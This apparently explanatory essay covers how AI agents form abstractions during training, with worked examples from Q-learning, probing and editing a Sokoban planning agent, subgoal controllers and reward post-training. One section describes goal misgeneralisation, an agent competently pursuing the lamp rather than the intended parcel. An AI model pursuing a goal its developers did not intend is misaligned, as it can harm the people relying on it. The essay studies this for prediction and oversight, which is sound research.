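# How AI agents form abstractions during training, and whether these make their behaviour more or less predictable

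## What an abstraction is, and what it means to predict an agent

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in sequence to achieve something. A small neural network that steers a character through a video game is an agent, and so is a large language model that edits files, runs programs and reads the results. The behaviour of these systems comes from a training process that developers set up, rather than from instructions they write out. An abstraction is a grouping of different situations that an agent treats as the same, responding to what they have in common. Many agents form such groupings during training.

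Researchers disagree about whether abstractions make an agent's behaviour easier to predict. The question matters most in situations that training didn't cover, because nobody has seen how the agent acts in them. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but some arises because "abstraction" has several precise definitions and people may mean different things when they call an agent predictable.

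### Training by reward

Most agents learn to act through a loop called reinforcement learning. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that receives an input carrying some information about its environment, chooses an action, and gets a reward if the action brings about whatever counts as success. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next.

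In a toy example, a corridor of five cells contains an agent, a parcel and a lamp. On each step the agent moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is. If it tries to move into an end wall, it also stays where it is. The parcel and the lamp do not move. The agent earns a point for every step it spends in the parcel's cell, and earlier points count for more. Since things can share a cell, the corridor has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible states.

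One classical method for such a task is Q-learning, which David Abel's thesis *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then a random one, so that it also learns about the alternatives. After each step it moves one estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

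Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount γ, at most 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates approach the true values, and picking the action with the highest estimate becomes the optimal policy.

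Instead of such a table, large agents use a network that computes the action from the input. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to make actions that led to reward more likely. An adjustment made in response to one state therefore also changes behaviour in others, including states the agent has never encountered.

Developers train a language-model agent in a sequence of stages called its training pipeline. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, then usually to imitate examples of good answers. They train it by reward only after that, and the reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. By then the network has already learned a great many groupings from text. During reward training, the state is the text in front of the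 model, including instructions and the output of tools, and an action is the next piece of text or a command to a tool.

Now suppose that in training the lamp always stands over the parcel. The agent sees 25 of the 125 states, one for each pairing of its own cell with the parcel's. The other 100, with the lamp and parcel in different cells, are out of distribution, meaning that they are of a kind that did not occur in training. If the developers had held back three of the 25 states at random, those three would be new to the agent but not out of distribution, because it would have seen many others like them.

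### Abstraction as a many-to-one map

Formally, a state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s), with several states mapped to the same abstract state. The agent learns and acts using only φ(s). Abel's example is a wide hallway with an exit along its far end. Sideways position doesn't affect what the agent should do, so an abstraction that keeps only the agent's distance along the hallway reduces an N × M grid to M abstract states. This speeds up learning because a single experience in one state updates the estimate for every state in its group, as Lehnert, Littman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*.

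Agents can also group actions. Abel's thesis uses "options", each consisting of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, "go to the doorway" is an option that covers many sequences of single steps. The doorway is then a subgoal, an intermediate state that the agent steers towards over many steps.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five types of rule for deciding which states an agent can safely group together. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task: its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The table lists the five types from strictest to loosest, with the smallest number of groups each allows in the corridor when the reward depends on the parcel.

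| States may share a group only if they agree on… | Groups in the corridor | Is the best plan on the groups optimal in the full task? |
|---|---|---|
| the reward for each action and the chances of moving to each group | 25 | Yes |
| the value of each action under every policy on the groups | 25 | Yes |
| the value of each action when the agent acts optimally afterwards | 17 | Yes |
| the best action and its value | 9 | Yes |
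| the best action | 3 | Not always |

All five maps drop the lamp, which doesn't affect the reward. Each of the 25 groups is a pairing of the agent's cell with the parcel's cell. The nine groups record only the parcel's direction and distance from the agent, and the three groups are "parcel to the left", "parcel to the right" and "parcel here". A map that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in all the rows below it.

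The bottom row is marked "not always" because a learner may fail to find the right rule, even though states that share a best action can share one. A learner that sees only the groups has to average rewards and transitions within each, and the averages can favour the wrong action. The three-group map of the corridor happens to avoid this problem, but a small grid world in Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* does not. Its states have two coordinates, a colour and a counter. A map needs both to preserve the best action and its value, but only one to preserve the best action alone. Planning on that one coordinate yields a worse policy. Q-learning on groups that share only a best action can also settle on a suboptimal policy.

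### What survives a change of task

The looser a map is, the more specific it is to the task that produced it. If the corridor is bent into a ring, so that a step left from cell 1 leads to cell 5, an agent in cell 1 should go left to reach a parcel in cell 5 and right to reach one in cell 2. The three-group map fails because it puts those two states together. The 25-group map keeps them apart and remains sound, although the agent has to learn a new policy on it. The maps with nine and 17 groups also happen to work, because both record distance. If the corridor stays straight but the agent is penalised for standing on the parcel, it must move right off a parcel in cell 1 and left off one in cell 5. The maps with three and nine groups fail because they put these two states together. If the reward moves to the lamp, every map in the table fails.

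Lehnert and colleagues work through a similar case on a 3 × 3 grid where the agent earns a reward by entering the right-hand column. A map that predicts the sequence of rewards merges the cells of each column, leaving three groups. A map used only to maximise reward can merge all nine cells, because "move right" is always the best action. The researchers then reward a different column and move a barrier, which changes both the rewards and the dynamics. The column map still works, but the one-state map fails because the agent now needs to know which column it is in to choose between left and right.

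Maps that preserve dynamics and reward carry over to a new task only if the task fits the old grouping. According to *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), such a map works only for new rewards that depend on some or all of the same causal variables as the old one. If a robot formed its map while learning to open door A, the map contains nothing about door B. The system in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), which learns control from images, has the same limit. Dropping whatever does not affect its one reward protects it from visual distractions, but it must relearn the representation when the reward changes.

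An agent can reuse an abstraction on more tasks if the abstraction keeps more information. Wolfe and Barto (2006), in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*, tested this on a ten-bit counter that an agent could raise or lower by one. The agent faced ten randomly generated tasks in sequence, each rewarding a particular setting of two of the bits. One algorithm grouped states by value and built a new abstraction for every task. The other kept the dynamics of the two bits, regardless of the reward. Its abstractions were four or five states larger, and its performance dipped at the start of the first three or four tasks while the abstraction grew. After that it reused the abstraction, and its peak performance was about the same as the first algorithm's. The trade-off is general, though the counter is a toy problem. An abstraction that keeps enough of the dynamics amounts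 to a world model, which is information sufficient to predict how the environment responds to actions, and it takes more memory than an abstraction built for one purpose.

### Two rules that fit the same training

If an agent in the straight corridor acts correctly in all 25 training states, what will it do in the other 100?

If the agent's policy is a lookup table with a separate entry for each state, training has fixed 25 entries and left the rest open. With three possible actions in each of 100 states, there are 3^100 possible behaviours, about 5 × 10^47, and the observer cannot rule out any of them.

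Suppose instead that the observer knows the agent has one of two abstractions, and so follows either "go to the parcel" or "go to the lamp". This leaves two possible behaviours. Both rules give the same action in all 25 training states. They also give the same action in 40 of the other 100 states, where both objects lie on the same side of the agent. They give different actions in the remaining 60 states. The agent stands on one of the objects in 40 of these and between them in 20.

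The abstraction therefore greatly narrows the possibilities, but an observer cannot tell from the training reward which of the two rules the learner follows, because both earn the same reward. More training on the same 25 states would not help. Which rule the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data. The observer could identify the rule with a single test in one of the 60 states where the two rules differ.

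The observer also makes a different kind of mistake. An observer guessing the entries of an arbitrary lookup table will be right about a third of the time, with errors scattered throughout. An observer choosing between the two rules will be right in either all 100 states or only 40, and any errors will all come from choosing the wrong rule. If the agent was meant to fetch the parcel but goes straight to the lamp, this is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a different goal that coincided with the intended one during training.

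The argument depends on knowing that the agent has learned "one of two abstractions", and an observer of a real agent can rarely be sure of this. "Go to the nearer object" also fits the 25 training states, as does a patchwork of heuristics, which are rules that each work in some training situations without following the structure that made them work.

Ried and colleagues built a richer example of the contrast between table and abstraction. Their agent meets 27 objects, identified only by number, and predicts the outcome of one of six experiments on each. Three hidden variables (mass, size and charge, with three values each) determine every outcome. An agent can memorise which predictions earn a reward, or it can form something that corresponds to the three variables. Both kinds of agent may score perfectly on familiar objects, but the agents with identifiable variables did noticeably better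 when they had to extend what they had learned to new experiences. However, the architecture was designed so that an outsider could find such variables in it, and ordinary neural networks are not designed this way.

### What an observer might want to predict

In January 2026 Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, argued that the useful target is seldom the full list of an agent's actions. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot forecast every turn of the wheel and does not need to. The passenger needs to know beforehand whether the car will arrive safely. This is predictability of competence, and it is separate from competence itself. Take a system that routes complaints to one of five departments. If it is always right, an observer can forecast its success perfectly, and the same goes for a system that is always wrong. If it picks departments at random,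 the best forecast is a 20 per cent chance of success every time, and no cleverness will improve on that. (Zhou and colleagues also put the random router's predictability at 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect. By their own definition this looks too low, since an observer who always forecast failure would be right four times in five.)

Their formal measure of predictability is the smallest average error that any predictor in a given family can reach on a limited budget, so it depends on the observer. In their illustration, six self-driving systems each succeed 62.5 per cent of the time. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two more systems' on both, while no simple function of these features predicts when the last two succeed. All six would look like noise to an observer without the right feature. Likewise, an agent that follows the lamp will seem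 erratic to somebody who records only the parcel's cell, although its rule is very simple.

Predicting whether an agent will stay competent is different from predicting what it will aim at. In the corridor, an observer might be sure that the agent will walk straight to an object and stop there, but have no idea which object. Knowing only that the agent will be competent is often enough for a harmless task, but not when the agent has access to valuable systems, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong aim can do more damage than a confused one.

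Behaviour can also vary between runs, and "run" has two meanings. It can mean one trained agent acting again from the same state, where its choice may differ because many policies include some randomness. It can also mean repeating the training from another random starting point, which produces another agent. If ten corridor agents were trained identically except for their starting points, six could follow the lamp and four the parcel. Each would be coherent, in the sense that its choices follow one consistent pattern, but nobody could have said in advance which kind the next training run would produce.

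An observer's predictions depend on what information the observer has. The agent's behaviour in the training states does not show whether it is pursuing the lamp or the parcel, but its internals might. Its training history shows that the two objects always appeared together, so the observer knows to test the agent with them apart. If an earlier training stage rewarded the agent for finding lamps, that would strongly suggest it will go to the lamp.

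### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers examine an agent's internals by looking at its activations, the numbers its network computes between input and action. The simplest tool is a probe. The researcher runs the agent through many states, stores the activations, and labels each state with a concept such as the parcel's cell. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to recover the label from the activations and tests it on states it wasn't trained on. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

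A network's activations may carry information about a concept without that information affecting what the agent does. The corridor agent receives the positions of both objects as input, so its early layers will probably contain the parcel's cell even if it steers only by the lamp. In the 25 training states, the parcel and the lamp are always in the same cell, so even a perfectly accurate probe fitted to those states could be detecting either object's position. A powerful probe may also compute a concept that the network never formed, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes for arbitrary labels.

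An intervention tests whether the agent uses the information encoded in its activations. The researcher changes the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as expected. For example, with the agent in cell 3 and the parcel and lamp both in cell 5, the researcher overwrites the activations for the parcel's position so that they encode cell 1. An agent that steers by the parcel should then turn left, while one that steers by the lamp should continue right. To make this edit, the researcher must already have located the parcel's code separately from the lamp's, so the probe and the intervention depend on each other.

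A successful edit is much better evidence than an accurate probe. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the edit may have missed the part that matters. Large edits can also produce activation patterns that no real input would, and the agent's behaviour may then be a poor guide to how it behaves without the edit.

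## How abstractions form during training

Before training, a network's weights are random, and its activations group situations by little more than the similarity of their inputs. Training updates produce the groupings that probes and interventions later find, and the geometry of even a single update explains a good deal about them.

Take a network for the corridor with one hidden layer. The input x has a 1 for the cell that each object occupies and a 0 everywhere else. The hidden vector is h = Wx, and the score for "move right" is w · h, where w is a list of output weights. Suppose the score in state x falls short of what training demands by an amount e. A gradient step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Applied to W, it moves the hidden vector of any other state x′ by

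Δh(x′) = η · e · (x · x′) · w

where η is the step size and x · x′ counts the objects that are in the same cell in both states.

Training pushes the network's representations of all states where the correct action is "right" in the same direction, w, so they become more alike along w. It doesn't change how they differ at right angles to w. The network stops depending on those differences but doesn't erase them, which is why a probe can find information that the agent never uses.

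The factor x · x′ determines how much a correction for one state carries over to another. In the corridor's training states, the lamp is always over the parcel, so each step changes the weights for the lamp's cell and the parcel's cell by the same amount.

Convergence of this kind also appears in networks with many layers. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in hidden squares on boards that contained simple objects. Partway through the network, the vectors for squares with related meanings moved close together, so later layers could apply one computation to all of them. The networks could also complete boards they hadn't seen, and manipulating the shared representations changed their answers. The task involved no actions, so the results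 are evidence about the mechanism and not about agents.

### How far concepts line up

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved a small version of this process exactly. Their data vary two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They average the hidden vectors in each of the four classes, then compute the difference vector from red circle to red square and the one from blue circle to blue square. The cosine of the angle between these two vectors is the abstraction score α. If α is 1, the network encodes shape in the same direction for both colours, and a later layer can use that one direction to treat all squares alike. If α is 0, the direction that encodes shape for red items carries no information about the shape of blue ones.

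This is a narrower meaning of "abstraction" than a many-to-one map, but the two are connected, because a direction in the network that is perfectly aligned with shape groups all squares together, regardless of their colour.

The average vector of each class splits into an overall mean, a shape part S, a colour part C, and an interaction part SC that depends on the combination. The red difference is then 2(S + SC) and the blue difference is 2(S − SC). With S and SC at right angles, the cosine works out as

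α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |SC|² / |S|²

The score therefore depends on a race between two quantities. Write λ for the squared size of either part, up to a constant. In a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, Yang and colleagues show that each λ obeys

dλ/dt = 2γaλ / (1 + γλ)²

Here a is the strength of that part in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the training targets, and γ is larger when the penalty on big output weights is weaker. While λ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and λ grows exponentially at a rate set by a. Once λ is large, growth slows until λ is roughly proportional to the square root of a × t.

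Suppose the interaction is a quarter as strong as shape in the inputs and a sixteenth as strong in the targets. A randomly initialised network starts with an alignment, α, close to that of its inputs, which is 0.6. In the exponential phase, shape grows at 64 times the rate of the interaction, and α climbs towards 1. Then the growth of shape slows while the interaction is still growing exponentially, and α falls. In the end the ratio of the interaction to shape is √(1/64), or one eighth, and α settles at 0.78.

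The general law for the endpoint has the same form as the score, with ν replaced by the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and targets. At the endpoint, α equals 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no interaction. The peak depends instead on the size of the starting weights. The smaller they are, the closer α comes to 1 and the longer it stays there, so on a fixed training schedule a temporary alignment can look permanent. Adding layers raises the endpoint when the targets are cleaner than the inputs. In the example, three hidden layers would raise it from 0.78 to 0.84.

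Real networks have nonlinearities between layers, which make perfect alignment even rarer. Yang and colleagues prove that, for two common types of nonlinearity, passing activations through it can only weaken a positive α. They also find that with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, clean targets no longer guarantee a perfect score, because the inputs must be reasonably clean too.

The experimental results broadly match the theory. In a deep image network trained on pictures of coloured shapes, α rose, fell and levelled off well below 1. In smaller image networks, trained from 20 different starting points, larger initial weights lowered the peak and extra depth raised the final score. The researchers also removed a single nonlinearity in Gemma 4, one of Google's open language models, and measured how well 18 concepts, such as English versus Spanish, lined up across word pairs. Alignment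 improved for all 18. For 17 of them, probes fitted to some word pairs transferred to others at least as well as before, though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

Imperfect alignment makes probes less reliable on kinds of items they were not fitted to. Under the model's assumptions, a shape probe fitted to red items misclassifies blue ones with probability Φ(−kα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k measures how well the blue classes are separated. With k = 2, the error is about 2 per cent at α = 1 and 16 per cent at α = 0.5. A monitor validated in one setting can therefore fail in another, even though the concept is present in both.

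The theory assumes a fixed set of examples with fixed targets. An agent trained by reward has neither, because its behaviour determines which states it sees next, and the value of an action changes as the policy improves. The account of shared updates still applies to each step, but no one has derived an equivalent endpoint of training for agents.

### The Sokoban agent

For agents, the evidence comes from examining the internals of trained networks, and from saving copies during training to see when a concept appears. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used saved copies to study DeepMind's game-playing program. Early in training, the balance of pieces predicted the network's evaluation of a position. Subtler concepts such as mobility and king safety became important later. But AlphaZero's designers had given it the rules of chess and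 a search procedure, so it didn't have to learn how to look ahead.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that started without a world model or a planning algorithm. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle on an 8 × 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. It pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull a box or push two at once, so pushing a box into the wrong corner may make the level unsolvable. The agent loses 0.01 points for each step, gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains a further 10 for covering all four targets.

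The agent is "model-free", meaning it has no separate component for predicting what the environment will do. Its network uses a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next and run three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained the agent on 900,000 levels for 250 million steps of play, after which it solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels.

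The researchers guessed that a planning agent would need two concepts for each square. "Approach direction" is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. "Push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The correct values are known only after the episode ends, so a probe that reads them from the activations is picking up a forecast of the agent's own behaviour.

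The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers at a single square and had 160 parameters, too few to work out a route by themselves. Because the right answer for most squares is "never", the researchers scored the probes by F1 instead of plain accuracy. For a value such as "left", F1 combines the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct with the share of true "left" squares it finds. The researchers averaged F1 equally over the five values. The table shows these averages, calculated from the results for each value, with the range across the network's three layers.

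| Concept | Area the probe reads | Score from the agent's activations | Score from the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach direction | One square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Approach direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Push direction | One square | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Push direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square baseline is a weak comparison, because one square of the raw board reveals almost nothing about where a box will go. The 3 × 3 baseline includes neighbouring walls and boxes and does about twice as well, but it still scores far below the probes on the activations, which gain little from the larger area. The network has evidently gathered information from across the board and stored the result at the square it concerns.

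Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead keeps a timed list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead beat their baseline only slightly, even though they used a whole layer's activations and had 64 times as many parameters. This agent's abstraction is a map of what will happen at each place, with no explicit record of when it will happen.

#### Building and revising a plan

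When the two concepts are read off for every square at once, they form arrows across the board, which usually join into routes from boxes to targets. The arrows change between rounds of computation as the plan develops. Some routes grow forward from a box, others grow backward from a target, and several grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard algorithm that works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet.

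The researchers would call this planning only if the agent also evaluated the routes it drew and acted on them. In one level, the first route to appear took the upper-left box down through a corridor to the nearest target. That route was short but would have failed, because the agent would have been in the corridor behind the box, with no way round to push it sideways. Over the next few rounds, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the agent reassigned boxes to different targets when two routes conflicted. It also formed workable plans on boards unlike those in training, such as boards with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through.

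These examples come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, so they show that the agent can revise a plan, but not how often it does. In a larger test, the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes. This gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, during which the decoded plans became steadily more accurate predictions of its later actions.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which a box sits next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels when it moved immediately, but it solved the vast majority when it first stood still and had time to think. An observer who knew that the agent plans, but not how long its plans take to form, would have wrongly predicted that it would succeed when it moved immediately.

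#### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box. At squares along the short route, they added the direction in activation space that a probe had learned for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the appropriate move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers added random directions of similar size.

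| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe direction | Agent's path: random direction | Box's path: probe direction | Box's path: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control test for the agent's path, a random push diverted the agent onto the long route about three times in ten, and the result varied greatly between directions. Some of the targeted edits' effect may therefore come simply from disturbing the short route. The comparison is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where targeted edits succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and random ones 4.1 per cent. Edits that were too strong worked less well.

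Edits could also improve the agent's play. In the corridor levels that the agent failed without extra thinking steps, adding the missing piece of the plan let it succeed without them. The decoded arrows can therefore replace some of the additional computation.

#### When the plans appear

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and fitted new probes to each copy to measure how well formed its approach and push concepts were. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved when it had to stand still for five steps first. The agent gained more from this thinking time as its concepts became better formed, and copies with poorly formed concepts gained little.

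Most of this development happened in the first fifth of training. The concepts became slightly clearer after that, but the agent spent the remaining 200 million steps mostly refining an approach it already had. Together with the edits, this timing is strong evidence that the agent plans with these concepts. The timing alone would prove little, because two abilities that emerge together may share a cause without one producing the other.

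The agent's designers built in part of this. The network's layers have the same layout as the board and apply the same weights at every square, so the agent did not have to learn that a wall in one corner works like a wall in another. It did learn during training to represent future pushes, extend routes and reject bad ones. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of similar plans in a network of another type and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

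### What the weights do

The probes show which plans the agent holds, but not how its weights produce them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how the weights do this in a separately trained network of the same design. Each layer's 32 numbers per square form 32 "channels", each a map of the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many have a clear meaning. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will go right. The researchers could therefore read the plan directly, without fitting a probe.

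The researchers assigned 59 channels to the plan and 37 to other purposes, such as locating targets and applying short-term rules for choosing a move. They wiped what the 59 plan channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute them from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also wiped 37 plan channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

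The weights that connect these channels extend the plan. If the "right" channel is active at a square, they activate it at the next square to the right, and similar weights extend the plan backwards from the target. These weights encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the environment. Theorists have argued that any sufficiently capable agent must contain such a model. The weights that extend a route round a corner are weaker, so the agent tends to continue straight on until something stops it.

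Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights that lengthen a route also carry these negative values back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets an alternative grow. When two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. This is a concrete mechanism for the revisions that Bush and colleagues observed from outside. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and weights in four more networks trained from different starting points.

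The agent holds plans for later in separate channels. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done. Only then does the short-term channel for the second push become active. The agent doesn't record how many steps away a push is, but these channels partly make up for that by separating what comes next from what comes later.

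Understanding the mechanism also allowed Taufeeque and colleagues to extend it. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on a much larger board its routes have to stay active over greater distances. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. This is only one level, but it is a rare case in which people used their knowledge of an abstraction to work out both where it would fail and how to fix it.

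### Subgoals in models that predict actions

Unlike the Sokoban agents, which learned from reward, language-model agents begin by predicting text, much of which records people pursuing goals they never state. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) reproduced this situation on a small scale in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They recorded expert agents visiting coloured cells in a set order and trained networks to predict each next action from what came before. The data contained no rewards or goal labels. One environment was a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot had to control eight joints to walk between four colours.

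A network trained to predict an expert's moves is under pressure to represent the expert's goals. From the same cell of a grid, the expert will go left if it is heading for red and up if it is heading for blue, so a network that infers the destination will make fewer errors. The network benefits from grouping together all the paths that suggest the expert is heading for red, because they call for the same prediction.

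In the grid, a subgoal was a pair of colours to visit in turn, and there were four such pairs, so guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. Linear probes recovered the current subgoal with about 30 per cent accuracy in the early layers and about 50 per cent from the middle of the network onwards. The expert's first few steps often fit several destinations, which helps explain why accuracy was not higher. The probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the expert moved on.

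The networks had to predict the next observation as well as actions, with a small weight on observations in the grid and a larger one for the robot. When that weight was very low in the grid, some networks failed to form usable subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect this is peculiar to their environment, but it leaves some doubt about whether predicting actions alone would have been enough.

#### Steering by subgoal

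The researchers then froze each network and added a "controller" for every subgoal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activation vector e in one layer to e + Ue at each step. They trained each controller so that switching it on would make the network behave like an expert heading for that subgoal. Switching on the controllers in the right order made the network complete the whole task.

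The test tasks were longer than the training tasks. In the grid, training sequences had three subgoals and test sequences had six. In both the grid and the robot tasks, none of the transitions between consecutive subgoals in the test had appeared in training. The controlled networks still had a high success rate. Control worked best from the middle layers, although probes could still read the subgoal close to the output. The network seems to have already begun turning the goal into individual movements by the later layers, so editing the goal there comes too late.

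#### Finding where one subgoal ends

Up to this point the researchers had supplied the subgoal labels. They next trained a second network, a "metacontroller", to produce the controllers without any. At each step it proposes a new code z̃ and mixes it with the old one:

z(t) = β(t) · z̃(t) + (1 − β(t)) · z(t−1)

The code determines which controller acts on the frozen network. The old code stays in place when β is 0, and a new one replaces it when β is 1. During training, the metacontroller receives the whole recording, including the future, and is trained to help the network predict actions while passing on as little information as possible. The solution that passes on the least information is to send one code per subgoal and hold it until the subgoal is complete.

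The metacontroller learned this solution. Its β stayed near 0 and jumped to about 1 at almost exactly the steps where the expert's subgoal changed, even for the robot, which moves continuously. When the researchers trained both networks together instead of freezing the first, the boundaries mostly disappeared and the system tended to switch once, at the start. The division into subgoals therefore depended on what the first network had already learned from prediction.

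The individual codes were less dependable than the boundaries. Inserting a code for "go to blue" partway through a walk raised the robot's rate of reaching blue from 23 to 36 per cent. Inserting the code for the second colour in a pair that the robot had never visited in succession raised success from 10 to 24 per cent. Kobayashi and colleagues collected these codes from other layouts by noisy sampling, which probably lowered the figures. Even so, the robot missed its subgoal more often than it reached it.

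### Reward training in language models

The last stage of the experiment is directly relevant to language-model agents, which also learn first by prediction and then by reward. Kobayashi and colleagues rewarded the pretrained networks only for completing an entire test task. They used a version of GRPO, a common method for training language models by reward, which samples many attempts and makes the better ones more likely. This failed because the networks chose one action at a time and completed the task only about once in a million attempts, so there was almost nothing to reinforce. The networks kept repeating sequences like those in their training data and did not produce new orders of subgoals.

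The same networks learned the task when reward was used to train the choice of metacontroller codes, with each code held until the next switch. This worked partly because six choices among four subgoals give only 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, so random choice would find the right one about once in 4,096 attempts if each code worked perfectly. Reward was also easier to assign because it had to be traced back to a handful of choices instead of dozens of movements. When the researchers forced a new code at every step, the system started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve.

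In this experiment the networks already had the necessary subgoals, but ordinary reward training still couldn't combine them. That fits a common-sense limit of reward training, which can only strengthen what an agent already does sometimes. Large language models try a far wider range of things than these small networks, so this limit may affect them less often. But it does mean that the groupings a model acquires in pretraining influence what reward training can later build.

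It is harder to establish whether reward training also creates new skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) defines skills as reusable primitives needed to solve a reasoning task, and draws a graph of which skills depend on which. It notes that most research on how models combine skills has studied examples given in the prompt or training on worked answers, and that the effect of reinforcement learning is much less well understood.

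Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied that effect in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Every solution can be drawn as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. For example, with 2, 3, 5 and 7, (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40 combines two separate calculations, whereas 2 × (7 + (5 − 3)) = 18 nests each step inside the next. A branch that appears in many solutions is a reusable skill, and the shape of the tree shows how the model has combined its skills. The shape also distinguishes a model that has learned to combine skills from one that has only learned to write longer answers.

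After reward training, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes absent from training. This is good evidence that they recombined skills, but much weaker evidence that they learned new basic skills, since the smallest branches are sums that a pretrained language model can already do. To demonstrate a new skill, a study would have to show that the model could not produce it before reward training, even in a very large number of attempts.

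Bush and colleagues compare the way the Sokoban agent revises its routes to the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which learned to stop and correct its own working. The behaviours are similar, but the Sokoban network started from random weights, so its training must have produced the ability. DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people notice their mistakes, so reinforcement learning may only have made a familiar pattern more frequent.

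The Countdown models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, though they could in principle assemble both. Among trees of the same depth, those that nest to the right remained fragile throughout training, probably because a model writing from left to right must commit to the outer numbers before it has worked out the inner calculation. Someone who knew only that the models reuse subtasks would expect trees of equal depth to be equally easy, and would overestimate the models' performance on those that nest to the right.

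## The view that capable agents must model the world, and so become easier to predict

The weights that extend routes in the Sokoban network encode part of how the game works, although its designers never gave it a model of the game. Some researchers argue that this was bound to happen, because an agent can't succeed at many different long tasks without learning how its environment responds to its actions. Agents in the same environment should then end up with similar knowledge of it, and an observer who shares that knowledge can work out what a competent agent will do.

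The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against this view in 1991. He said that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Conant and Ashby's influential "good regulator theorem" (1970) is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, which would contradict Brooks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem proves much less. It shows that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. A controller that takes the same action in every state would meet this condition. They also prove a stronger result.

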